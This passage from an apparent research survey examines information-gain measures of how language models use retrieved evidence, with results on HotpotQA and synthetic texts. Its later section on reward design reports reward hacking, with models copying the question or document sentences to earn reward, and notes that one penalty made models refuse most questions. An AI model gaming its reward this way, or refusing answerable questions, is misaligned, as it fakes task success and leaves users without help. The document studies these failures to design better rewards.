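- The gain is not enough. Two models may both gain 0.30, but if isolated evidence would have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other, they obtained 75 and 37.5 per cent of the possible benefit.
- Retrieval recall, the share of the supporting passages that the search finds, is not enough. The model may receive every passage and still answer wrongly.

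The algebra is sound, because the fraction depends on three scores and one number can't determine it. But the argument assumes that evidence use means this fraction. Like a difference in accuracy, the fraction doesn't show how many answers the documents corrected and how many they made wrong, or whether the model read the documents for questions it could already answer. Xia accepts this limit and describes the fraction as a measure of behaviour, not of what happens inside the model.

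The proposed protocol puts the same questions to the same model in four conditions: no evidence, the full text with distracting passages, the passages chosen by a search, and the supporting passages alone. The table gives the results for three models on artificial texts and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1, from 0 to 1), and the last two columns give the fraction of the benefit obtained:

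| Model and data | No evidence | Full text | Retrieved | Supporting passages | Fraction, full text | Fraction, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, artificial | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.583 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3-14B, artificial | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.535 | 0.994 |
| Gemma3-12B, artificial | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 | 0.515 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 | 0.906 | 0.639 |
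| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.557 |
| Gemma3-12B, HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 | 0.719 | 0.536 |

The models did better with retrieved passages on the artificial texts but better with the full text on HotpotQA, where the search often missed a passage needed to answer the question. The other two models, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B, showed the same pattern. Better search methods narrowed some of the gaps on the real questions but didn't reverse the result.

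As the artificial texts grew from 4,000 to 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B's fraction for the full text fell from 0.999 to 0.599, 0.301 and 0.163, and the other two models ended up almost as low. The evidence was spread evenly over ten positions. If only about 4,800 tokens of each input had reached the model, the evidence would have been visible in 60, 30 and 15 per cent of the texts at the three longer lengths, which is very close to these results. Xia set a limit of 32,768 tokens, so the software shouldn't have cut the inputs short, but the match is close enough that somebody should check for this before attributing the decline to poor use of long texts.

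The fraction is also meaningless where isolated evidence doesn't help. Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions into 38 groups, and 9 or 10 of the groups had this problem for each model. All were groups of comparison questions, on which the models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 with no evidence. The measure therefore excludes many questions that models can answer from memory, and the fractions in the table describe only the remaining groups.

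### Rewarding a model for information gain

Several studies from 2026 use information gain to train models as well as to test them. *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to read a long document in chunks and keep notes. It rewarded the notes according to their information gain per token for the correct answer, compared with having no notes. Adding this reward to the ordinary one for correct answers raised the score on one test of questions about long texts from 34.7 to 36.8 per cent, and on a test of remembering conversations from 10.0 to 12.8.

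A model can also earn such a reward in ways its designers didn't intend. When the researchers rewarded notes that made the question more probable, instead of the answer, the model soon learned to copy the question into its notes. When the answer is the target, the obvious risk is leakage, because notes containing only the correct answer would earn a high gain even if the model had guessed it. Han and colleagues give the reward only when the final answer is right, but that doesn't rule out this case. They warn that the model might keep whatever is strongly associated with the expected answer and drop important qualifications.

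The choice of comparison can close some of these loopholes. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search by comparing the retrieved documents with random documents from other questions, so the model gets no reward just for having extra text of the same length and format. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses a less strict comparison, telling the model to use its own knowledge in one condition and the given document in the other, so part of the measured gain may come from the changed instruction.

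Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, apply a stricter comparison to a model that writes training questions. A good question should require several passages, so they subtract the best score that any shortcut achieves:

$$g = \ell(A \mid q, c_{full}) - \max_{b \in B} \ell(A \mid q, b)$$

Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token of the answer *A*, and *c<sub>full</sub>* contains all the passages. The shortcuts *B* are no passage, each passage alone, and the result of a single search. In an invented example, the answer scores −0.2 with all the passages, −3.0 with none and −0.5 with one of them. The gain is 2.8 nats over no passage but only 0.3 over the best shortcut, because one passage is almost enough to predict the answer. A question that reveals its own answer would also have a small gain, and a separate check removes its gain reward altogether.

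Such leaks are common without these precautions. An earlier method, Dr. Zero, rewards questions for being difficult. The researchers found that more than 80 per cent of the questions it labelled as requiring several steps had involved no search, and that for most questions the answer was already in the starting passage. Training on questions from the new method raised accuracy on multi-step benchmarks by 1.7 to 9.5 percentage points over Dr. Zero, depending on the model.

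Rewarding a model for faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support, has a similar weakness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models trained with this reward learn to copy sentences from the documents. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept copying at its earlier level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Penalizing copying directly led the model to decline most questions.
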